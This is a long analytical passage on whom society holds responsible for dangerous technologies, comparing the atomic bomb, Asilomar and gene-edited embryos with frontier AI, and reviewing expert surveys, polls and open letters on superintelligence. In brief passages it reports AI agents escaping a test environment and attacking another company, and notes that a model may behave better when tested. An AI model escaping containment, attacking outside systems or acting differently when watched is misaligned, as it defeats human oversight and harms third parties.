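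In July the physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried to reach the president directly. The first version of his petition, which he based on moral considerations (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It received 59 signatures. To win more support, Szilard made the request milder. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked only that America not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard, 11 more than had signed the first version.

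In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) argued to colleagues at the other laboratories that scientists should put their opposition to using the atomic bomb on record "however small the chance" of influencing events. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, although protest was dangerous there and might have achieved nothing. The scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He thought the public's ignorance increased their responsibility, because nobody else was in a position to object.

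According to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Later lists in the same archive file classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the dates their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. If Dannen is right, Szilard may have underestimated the risk.

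By the time the Chicago scientists organised, they no longer controlled anything the government needed. Their laboratory had finished most of its work, and the army would soon have its bombs. A threat to stop work in 1943 would have had more force, but most of them still feared a German bomb then.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a statement in London that Albert Einstein had signed a week before he died. Nine other scientists signed it, including Rotblat. They said they were speaking as human beings, not as members of any nation, and asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. They argued that a ban on hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because if war broke out, each side would start building them again for fear that the other would.

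The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 appealed to governments, which could dismantle nuclear weapons, and to the public, who might press them to do so. Its eleven signatories had no such power themselves. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met unofficially from 1957 onwards. The American stockpile still grew to more than 31,000 warheads by 1967. The conferences gave the two sides a way to talk about arms control, though nobody can say how much of the later treaties they would have agreed on without them. Joseph Rotblat, one of the signatories, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organisation.

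### A moratorium that scientists kept

Biologists made their appeal about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species, before anyone had been hurt. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a tumour-causing virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, objected that the DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he held off on the work.

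By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy, to give *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance. Other scientists asked for the plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so they were not asking for an indefinite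 ban. Cohen and Boyer, two of the eleven signers, would have to accept the restriction themselves.

The National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the biologists' moratorium, despite protests from many scientists. Time magazine compared the appeal with one in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing research that could help build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results. Any group able to do the research can break such an agreement, which makes the biologists' success more impressive.

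About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed most work on recombinant DNA should resume, with containment to match its estimated risk. Minimal-risk work needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking, while high-risk work needed air locks, showers and treated exhaust air. The participants also wanted to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They deferred some experiments, including those with highly dangerous microbes and those that grew more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

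In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach. One category required bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so if 10 litres escaped, about 100,000 bacteria would survive. Weakened bacteria could therefore greatly reduce the danger, but the size of an experiment still mattered.

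The rules worked because of outside pressure as well as scientists' sense of obligation. The NIH funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its money. One Asilomar participant recalls in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that his job there was to tell the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous microbe escaped.

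Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. But he had less evidence in 1974, when nobody knew whether the new bacteria would spread. Pausing two types of experiment for seven months was a small sacrifice for finding out more, and would have been even if some other precaution later proved unnecessary.

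### Who decided at Asilomar

Only four participants weren't scientists, and one of them wrote the Genetic Literacy Project article. Journalists also attended, but only to report. An activist group, Science for the People, sent the conference an open letter accusing molecular biologists of usurping a decision that belonged to the public. The organisers had also focused the agenda on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, topics on which other people might have had more to say.

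The scientists' best defence is that the public learned of the danger from them. They published their appeal, invited the press and sent their recommendations to a government agency. But people who live near a laboratory share its risks, and telling them about those risks does not let them decide which to accept. An essay on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society says people now treat Asilomar as a near-mythic model of scientists governing themselves, and warns that such a model may win only the public's acquiescence.

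Many people objected. Time reports that newspapers ran alarming headlines after the conference, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council considered a ban that would have applied to Harvard and MIT. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the council instead set up a study commission, which recommended after six months that the NIH guidelines be made a city ordinance, and the council agreed. The ordinance contradicts the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the proposed legal controls became law.

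The Cambridge decision is good evidence that public involvement needn't end in a ban. Elsewhere, scientists fought legislation. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in 1977 after intense lobbying by biologists, including Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter. Kennedy's bill for a national commission never got out of a House committee. Zinder may have had good reasons to prefer guidelines to a law, but people can sincerely support a voluntary limit and still resist a binding one that would take the decision away from them.

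### A norm that one scientist broke

Forty years later, Berg and David Baltimore, another signer of the 1974 letter, urged similar caution about editing human embryos. The gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen point, and a child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to descendants. In March 2015, one group of scientists published a request in the journal *Nature* that researchers not edit human embryos. Another group, including Berg and Baltimore, wrote in *Science* to discourage anyone from using the technique to make a baby while its risks and ethics were still under discussion.

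That December, nearly 500 scholars, reporters and members of the public attended a summit in Washington. Its organisers accepted laboratory research on embryos. They said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed, but they didn't say who would judge whether society agreed.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced at the second summit, in Hong Kong, the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The editing did not fully succeed in either girl, and nobody knows how many unintended changes it made. The girls couldn't consent, and their parents had safer ways to avoid passing on the virus.

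The 2015 organisers controlled nothing that He Jiankui needed. He had a laboratory, volunteers and access to fertility treatment, and none of these depended on a single funder that might object. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did but did not make it a crime. In December 2019, too late to protect the twins, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a criminal offence.

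Several American scientists had known about his plans. Some advised him against them, but none warned the public. Like Darley and Latané's students, each may have supposed that someone else would act, and it wasn't obvious whom to tell. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended creating a way to report such research.

The norm probably deterred other people, since He Jiankui worked in secret and most scientists condemned him. But it was vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because one team was enough to do the harm. If 1,000 laboratories could make an edited baby and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do it is 63 per cent. With five laboratories, the chance would be 0.5 per cent.

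### Comparing the cases

The scientists' intentions explain only part of the difference in results. In a case study of Asilomar, Grace also considers the size of the field, commercial involvement and the risk of legislation.

| Case | Who could carry on the work | Visibility | Commercial stakes | Timing of the appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | One government, with others likely to follow | Secret | Small beside the military stakes | Weeks before use, except for Rotblat's departure | The government used the bomb, and an arms race followed |
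| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Three nuclear powers | Bombs known, designs secret | Small beside the military stakes | Ten years after first use | Talks between scientists, but larger arsenals |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field, mostly with public money | Fairly open | Small, but about to grow | A year after the key experiments | A pause, then guidelines that a funder could enforce |
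| Edited embryos, 2015–18 | Many laboratories and clinics | Easy to hide until a birth | Possible fertility business | Three years before the first known births | Most scientists complied, but one team did not |

Frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA in how few people would have to agree. There are so few frontier companies that each can learn fairly quickly what the others have promised. If five companies agreed not to start a certain kind of training run, the chance that at least one broke the agreement would reach 63 per cent only if each had an 18 per cent chance of doing so. But competition could easily push each company's chance that high.

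The greatest difference between genetic engineering in 1975 and AI today is money. In 1975 the Asilomar organisers could write that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech the next year, and a moratorium would have been harder to obtain once companies had investors and products, as AI companies already do. AI companies also have no equivalent of the NIH, which could enforce its rules without a new law because it funded the research.

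Governments might instead control something the companies need. Franck and colleagues proposed that international inspectors ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which a government could track in a similar way. However, counting chips doesn't reveal what a company is using them for, and a thief can copy a trained model far more easily than steal uranium.

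Containment is also less certain with AI. Biologists could weaken a bacterium and measure how well it survived, but an AI model, unlike a bacterium, might behave better because it is being tested. A company can't simply adopt Asilomar's rule of matching containment to risk, because it may be unable to tell how well its containment would work against a model more capable than any it has tested.

The 1974 letter is still a useful guide to drafting a pause. Its signers named the experiments they themselves would postpone and proposed a meeting to reconsider the restriction. An AI company could agree to postpone using new models to build their successors while continuing its other work. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a pause of this kind, but it is far shorter than the biologists' seven months, and Anthropic's competitors haven't agreed to it.

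The Manhattan Project also gives companies a reason to check their assumptions about rivals. Many scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and the project continued after that fear proved groundless. A company that races because it believes a rival is close behind should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind, and keep looking for it. Today's rivals may still be real, just as the Soviet Union soon became a real competitor in nuclear weapons.

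### Why famous cases mislead

These cases are famous because something memorable happened and someone wrote it down. Suppose scientists tried to restrain 100 dangerous technologies and succeeded with 10. If historians wrote about all 10 successes but only 10 of the failures, their readers would think restraint works half the time. Historians can also miss restraint, because a researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no disaster or conference to write about, so restraint may be more common than it appears.

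Secrecy hides other failures. While American biologists were debating their moratorium, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use the new biology for weapons, and outsiders learned its full extent only after defectors described it years later. The National Library of Medicine's statement that everyone observed the moratorium can therefore cover only laboratories whose work was known.

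The three cases aren't independent either. Szilard helped to organise both the 1939 appeal and the 1945 petition, Rotblat worked on the bomb and signed the manifesto, and Berg and Baltimore brought the example of Asilomar to the debate about embryos. AI researchers held their own conference at Asilomar in 2017. Each group based its methods partly on what earlier scientists were famous for, so the same few people and ideas recur.

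## Whom experts, employees and the public hold responsible

Szilard and Berg largely decided for themselves what they owed to strangers. Researchers have since asked AI experts and company employees who should deal with the dangers of AI, and pollsters have asked the public similar questions.

### What 272 experts answered

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It was a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. The method lets people correct misunderstandings and learn from one another, though some may also drift towards the majority view.

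To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and from colleagues suggested by participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. About 109 of the 272 respondents were instead approached through professional networks or nominated themselves. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are probably more worried about those risks than people who ignore it.

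The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, but each expert rated only those she said she knew about. Thirty-four experts rated environmental harm, and 163 rated the opacity of AI systems. They rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The table gives the median ratings for most of the risks, with reasons individual experts offered. "General-purpose developers" are companies whose models can do many different tasks, including the frontier companies.

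| Group | Median responsibility | A reason experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | 4–5 | They choose a model's design and default settings, so they can prevent harm at its source |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | They have to protect the public and can enforce rules |
| Users | At most 3 | People who share falsehoods online are to blame, but the platforms are better placed to stop it |
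| Other affected people | 2–3 | They "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk" |

The rating for users is the least certain, because the researchers elsewhere describe users as moderately to highly responsible for many risks.

Experts gave users and other affected people a median vulnerability rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and developers 3 or 4. The researchers compare this to aviation, where the public is most at risk from a crash but engineers and regulators have to prevent it. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give them strong reasons to do so. The researchers consider such mechanisms new or missing in AI.

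An expert can rate both a company and the government as primarily responsible for the same risk, so the ratings don't show which of them should act first. The researchers fear that both could fail together, because competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage and gives companies a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

A single rating also combines whether a group should take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and whether it helps to cause the harm. Two experts might both give a company a 4, one because they think it ought to act and the other because they think only that it could. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask the three questions separately.

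The experts thought action would help. On average, they put the chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 12 per cent if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. For a catastrophe caused by competition between developers, the figures were about 17 and 7 per cent. A catastrophe could be far less severe than human extinction, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The researchers didn't define "pragmatic" or ask which precautions would work, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

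### People with influence

For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people who can influence AI, from research institutions, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and campaigning organisations. They asked about forward-looking responsibility for making AI safe and democratic. Unlike surveys with fixed scales, interviews can show how people arrive at their answers. The two researchers had earlier applied five principles for dividing responsibility to the case of AI.

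The interviewees disagreed about how to divide responsibility, but influence was an important basis for assigning it, which is similar to the experts' reasoning in the Delphi study. Several interviewees thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require. This is helpful because saying "the industry is responsible for safety" doesn't commit anyone to act until someone specifies who will test which model by what date.

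Hedlund and Persson chose to interview people who already had influence over AI. When such people say that those with more influence should bear more responsibility, they are accepting a burden, which is to their credit, but they may also be defending their own position. Someone with no influence over AI might have first asked why these people have so much.

### Why some employees stay

After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies those dangers, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half. The Jerusalem Post's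 *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, which no employee can achieve from inside a company. The two may still agree about the danger.

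Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists three reasons why companies that acknowledge the danger keep building: they think the benefits outweigh the risks, they think they can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they expect others to build it anyway. Irving disputes the third, telling Reuters that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally.

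Asking only current employees whether their work helps is likely to overstate how many think it does, because those who disagree may have left. Suppose 100 safety researchers join frontier companies, and after a year 40 resign because they think they are doing no good. The 60 who remain will all say that the work reduces the danger, and an interviewer who talks only to them will miss the 40 who disagreed. Palisade partly avoided this problem by including former employees.

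But its sample was unrepresentative in other ways, as it acknowledges. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety staff were overrepresented. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Ladish was the only interviewee from Anthropic, whose staff supplied 533 of the 1,134 signatures on an employees' open letter, as copied in July by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, had earlier introduced Ladish as coming from Palisade itself in its podcast episode *Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control*.

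The interviewer also had a point of view. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes how the organisation helps people, including one who recently wrote a book on AI risks, explain those risks to wider audiences. This doesn't make the interviewees insincere. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind even invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, which gives her a financial reason to play down the danger. Palisade, however, had a reason to choose people who would emphasise it.

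Some employees who don't appear in the series hold similar views. According to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future AI systems, put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whose work Qureshi describes, interviews AI researchers off the record and goes to their parties. She met one with a quite different view, who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than people do. She doubts that most researchers agree with him, but any who did would have an unusual idea of what a safe transition should achieve.

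AI Impacts, a research project, ran a wider survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,489 respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, smartmania.cz reports. About one in ten of those contacted replied, so the results may not reflect what AI researchers in general believe. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they could make up half of the respondents but only a third of those contacted.

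### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked the public more about rules for AI than about who is to blame for its harms. In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants the United States to lead in technology. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred to keep the rules, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development.

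Some of the 80 per cent may merely accept delay for the sake of safety, and others may have been thinking mainly about their personal data, so the result doesn't show that they all want AI to slow down. When Gallup asked who should make the rules, allowing more than one answer, about half of the respondents named the government and about half wanted companies to agree on a shared set. Only about one in six would let each company write its own.

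In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Because this figure includes people who would accept superhuman AI on those conditions, it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The sponsors of the two polls want different things, which makes it more credible that few Americans put speed first.

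In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, about six in ten said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. The question would cover an employer who uses AI to sort job applications, but it hardly tests whether people think they could influence a decision to train a new model. A late 2024 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute came closer. Half of the about 3,500 people surveyed said current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values.

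Pew also found that about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and that about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. The Delphi experts held companies and governments most responsible, but people can hold a group responsible and still doubt that it will do its job. The public's doubts suggest that many people would want someone else to check on both.

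All these polls predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and opinions may have changed since. The respondents were American and British adults, so the results can't be generalized to the rest of the world.

### What agreement can't settle

If a panel of mill owners in 1830 had agreed, after three rounds of anonymous discussion, that parents were responsible for preventing children's injuries from the machines, nobody would now treat their agreement as evidence that they were right, because the owners had an interest in the answer and the children had no say in it.

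The Delphi panel had less at stake. About 4 per cent of those who named an employer worked for frontier companies and 5 per cent for governments, so most were assigning the hardest work to other people, which is easier than assigning it to oneself. The panel also included few of the people it judged vulnerable. Of the 211 experts who named a region, two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

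The experts' agreement is better evidence about facts than about fairness. If most of them say that a user can't make a model safe but its developer can, they are probably right, because this is within their expertise. Whether the developer should also pay compensation, or obey a limit that the public sets, depends on values. The researchers similarly say that further evidence could settle many disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about responsibility also depend on how much weight to give indirect causes.

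The ratings mostly fit the principle of ability, which assigns duties to those who can carry them out. This is partly because the researchers included skills and resources in their definition of responsibility. The companies that supply AI developers with computing power and data are an exception. They received comparatively low ratings, although a company that rents out chips for a training run could refuse to rent them. The researchers put both kinds of supplier in one group, which may have hidden the greater power of those who supply computing.

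Ability also depends on laws that the most powerful groups help to write. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic quietly circulated. Under the draft, the government could halt a training run only by convincing a court that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic later chose to wait about that long. A government with no stronger power than this could hardly fulfil the responsibility the experts gave it.

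Employees may lack the information they need to act. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that most insiders at frontier companies don't know whether their employer has an internal whistleblowing policy. A company could fix this with one email, and until it does, it has a weak case for blaming staff who stay silent.

Affected people may have more power than the panel thought. Wiblin argues that journalists, campaigners and objecting employees have already changed companies' behaviour with modest effort, partly because companies fear losing staff who come to see them as villains. He wants more people to do this work, so he has a reason to be optimistic about it. But his argument shows that a person's influence depends on whether others join her, which no rating of isolated users can measure.

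A low responsibility rating does not justify leaving affected people out of decisions. The experts were asked who was vulnerable and who should address each risk, but not who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Someone rated 5 for vulnerability and 2 for responsibility has a strong claim to be heard on that question.

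## Whom the public appeals ask to act

People who publish open letters and essays about superintelligence choose their own words, unlike survey respondents, who answer questions somebody else wrote. The wording of these appeals shows whom they want to act, what they want done, and whether they count themselves among the people who created the danger.

### The appeals of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. They asked whether "we" should develop minds that might replace us, and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. By "we" they meant everyone, though only a few companies could carry out the pause.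 They didn't mention their own part in the race, and one of them, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, launched an AI company that July.

In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote *Governance of superintelligence* with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They suggested that the leading companies might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, so the idea of pacing predates Amodei's essays. They also wanted an international agency to inspect the largest projects. They thought trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on".

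About a week later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei both signed. The statement doesn't use the word "we" or name anyone who should act, which made it easy to sign. The signatures showed that the heads of leading companies took the danger seriously, but didn't commit them to changing their work.

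### Calls for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is nearly as short but asks for much more. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". They describe superintelligence as a goal of leading companies, which implies that the companies could give it up. The signers include people who had no part in building AI, such as Prince Harry, and people who had a large part in it, such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made today's models possible. Hinton had told the New York Times in 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work, but the Statement doesn't mention what any signer contributed.

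The signers don't say who should enact the prohibition, how many scientists make a consensus, or whether the public buy-in has to come from one country or from all of them. If a consensus meant 90 per cent of researchers, a minority of just over a tenth could keep the prohibition in force for decades. If a majority of Americans were enough to lift it, people in other countries would have no say in the decision.

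Legislators have since tried to specify who would act and how. According to Common Dreams, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Under the bill, the United States would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On this view, a careful company does no good by building it first, and a ban in one country isn't enough. MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which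 a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 required, so the treaty would rule out every frontier model now in development.

MIRI's position depends on a far more pessimistic premise than the Statement does. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent can consistently sign the Statement but would need further reasons to accept limits as strict as MIRI's. Yudkowsky has written that he founded MIRI's forerunner in 2000 to build superintelligence and later concluded that it would be dangerous by default.

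### A request for the means to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" and that nobody yet has the means to use this option, but it doesn't say who should decide when to use it.

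The signers call themselves "we" in this request but write about their employers in the third person, as companies that believe they are close to automating AI research and are under competitive pressure not to slow down. A reader could easily forget that the signers are themselves automating it. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Amodei. A person who directs a company's research can assign a team to design such tools without waiting for the government.

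John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, made a similar point in a comment beside his signature. He wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. He signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, meaning that each company knows the others recognise the need too. This is valuable if companies are holding back only because they doubt one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which describes what companies want and doesn't show that they are unable to stop.

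### Amodei's change of mind

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January that humanity was entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". The word "handed" leaves out who is handing over that power, and Anthropic is one of the companies doing it. He did mention that he and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and training.

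Amodei asked little of governments at that point. He wanted companies to take precautions voluntarily and legislators to pass only a few simple rules, because rules coerce people who doubt the danger and who might be right. He thought stronger rules would need stronger evidence. Later in the essay he rejected even a substantial slowdown as untenable. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was affirming his commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

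By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outside experts test them before release. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. He wrote that "we now, globally and collectively" had to get a slow policy apparatus moving.

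In September, Amodei called for the slowdown he had rejected in January. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and said every frontier company should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack. He asked each company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He also called on companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle, and on democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

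He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is fair as applied to alignment research but weaker as applied to institutions, since governments could have spent those three years negotiating a treaty or training inspectors.

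In his November essay, Amodei proposes broader powers for regulators. According to Diario TI, they could block a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release, and an agency would set capability thresholds that companies could pass only with matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

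In the second part, Amodei also calls the question of whether to work on AI at all "haunting", says that Anthropic has made many mistakes, and admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". His defence is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic shows that a precaution is possible and competitors copy it. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. thezvi replies that Anthropic's lead also pushes competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that a company in second place could set the same example. Amodei accepts that it could, though he thinks the example would be less powerful.

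The meaning of "we" changes within one sentence of that essay. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which only governments could ensure, and then that "we would stop" if safe AI came to seem impossible, which is a promise about Anthropic. In the same sentence, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". These are different objections, since a pause that China joined might be desirable even if it is unlikely. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. Until he does, it is unclear whether his main disagreement with the Statement's signers is over feasibility or desirability.

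### Wang, Altman and Brockman

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote in a November 2026 post that "superintelligence is arriving" and that "how humanity acts over the next year" would greatly affect the future. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes and summarises, he also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, and called for "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'". The statistician Will Fithian agreed with the thrust of the post but noted that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should intervene to stop it. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop at once and that an international agreement be negotiated with China.

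In Wang's defence, a public warning from a company's head of AI may make it easier for competitors to say the same, and one executive can't commit the whole industry. But he could have said what he would recommend to Meta.

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. They warn that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they say OpenAI would sooner give up superintelligence permanently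 than let people lose control of their future to it. They think every frontier company should be willing to say the same. In 2023 they had described superintelligence as part of the path we are on.

In a post accompanying the essay, Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, but the essay leaves most of the decision to companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and don't say who would check that companies respected the limits. Altman and Brockman propose to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Society can hardly decide on such a limit,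 because only the companies can measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist has also admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

### The appeals side by side

| Appeal | Who "we" are | Who must act | What they must do | The writers' own part | Is superintelligence inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Everyone | AI companies, or else governments | Pause the largest training runs for six months | Not mentioned | No |
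| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | OpenAI, sometimes everyone | Leading companies and an international agency | Limit growth in capability and inspect large projects | OpenAI intends to build it | Very hard to stop |
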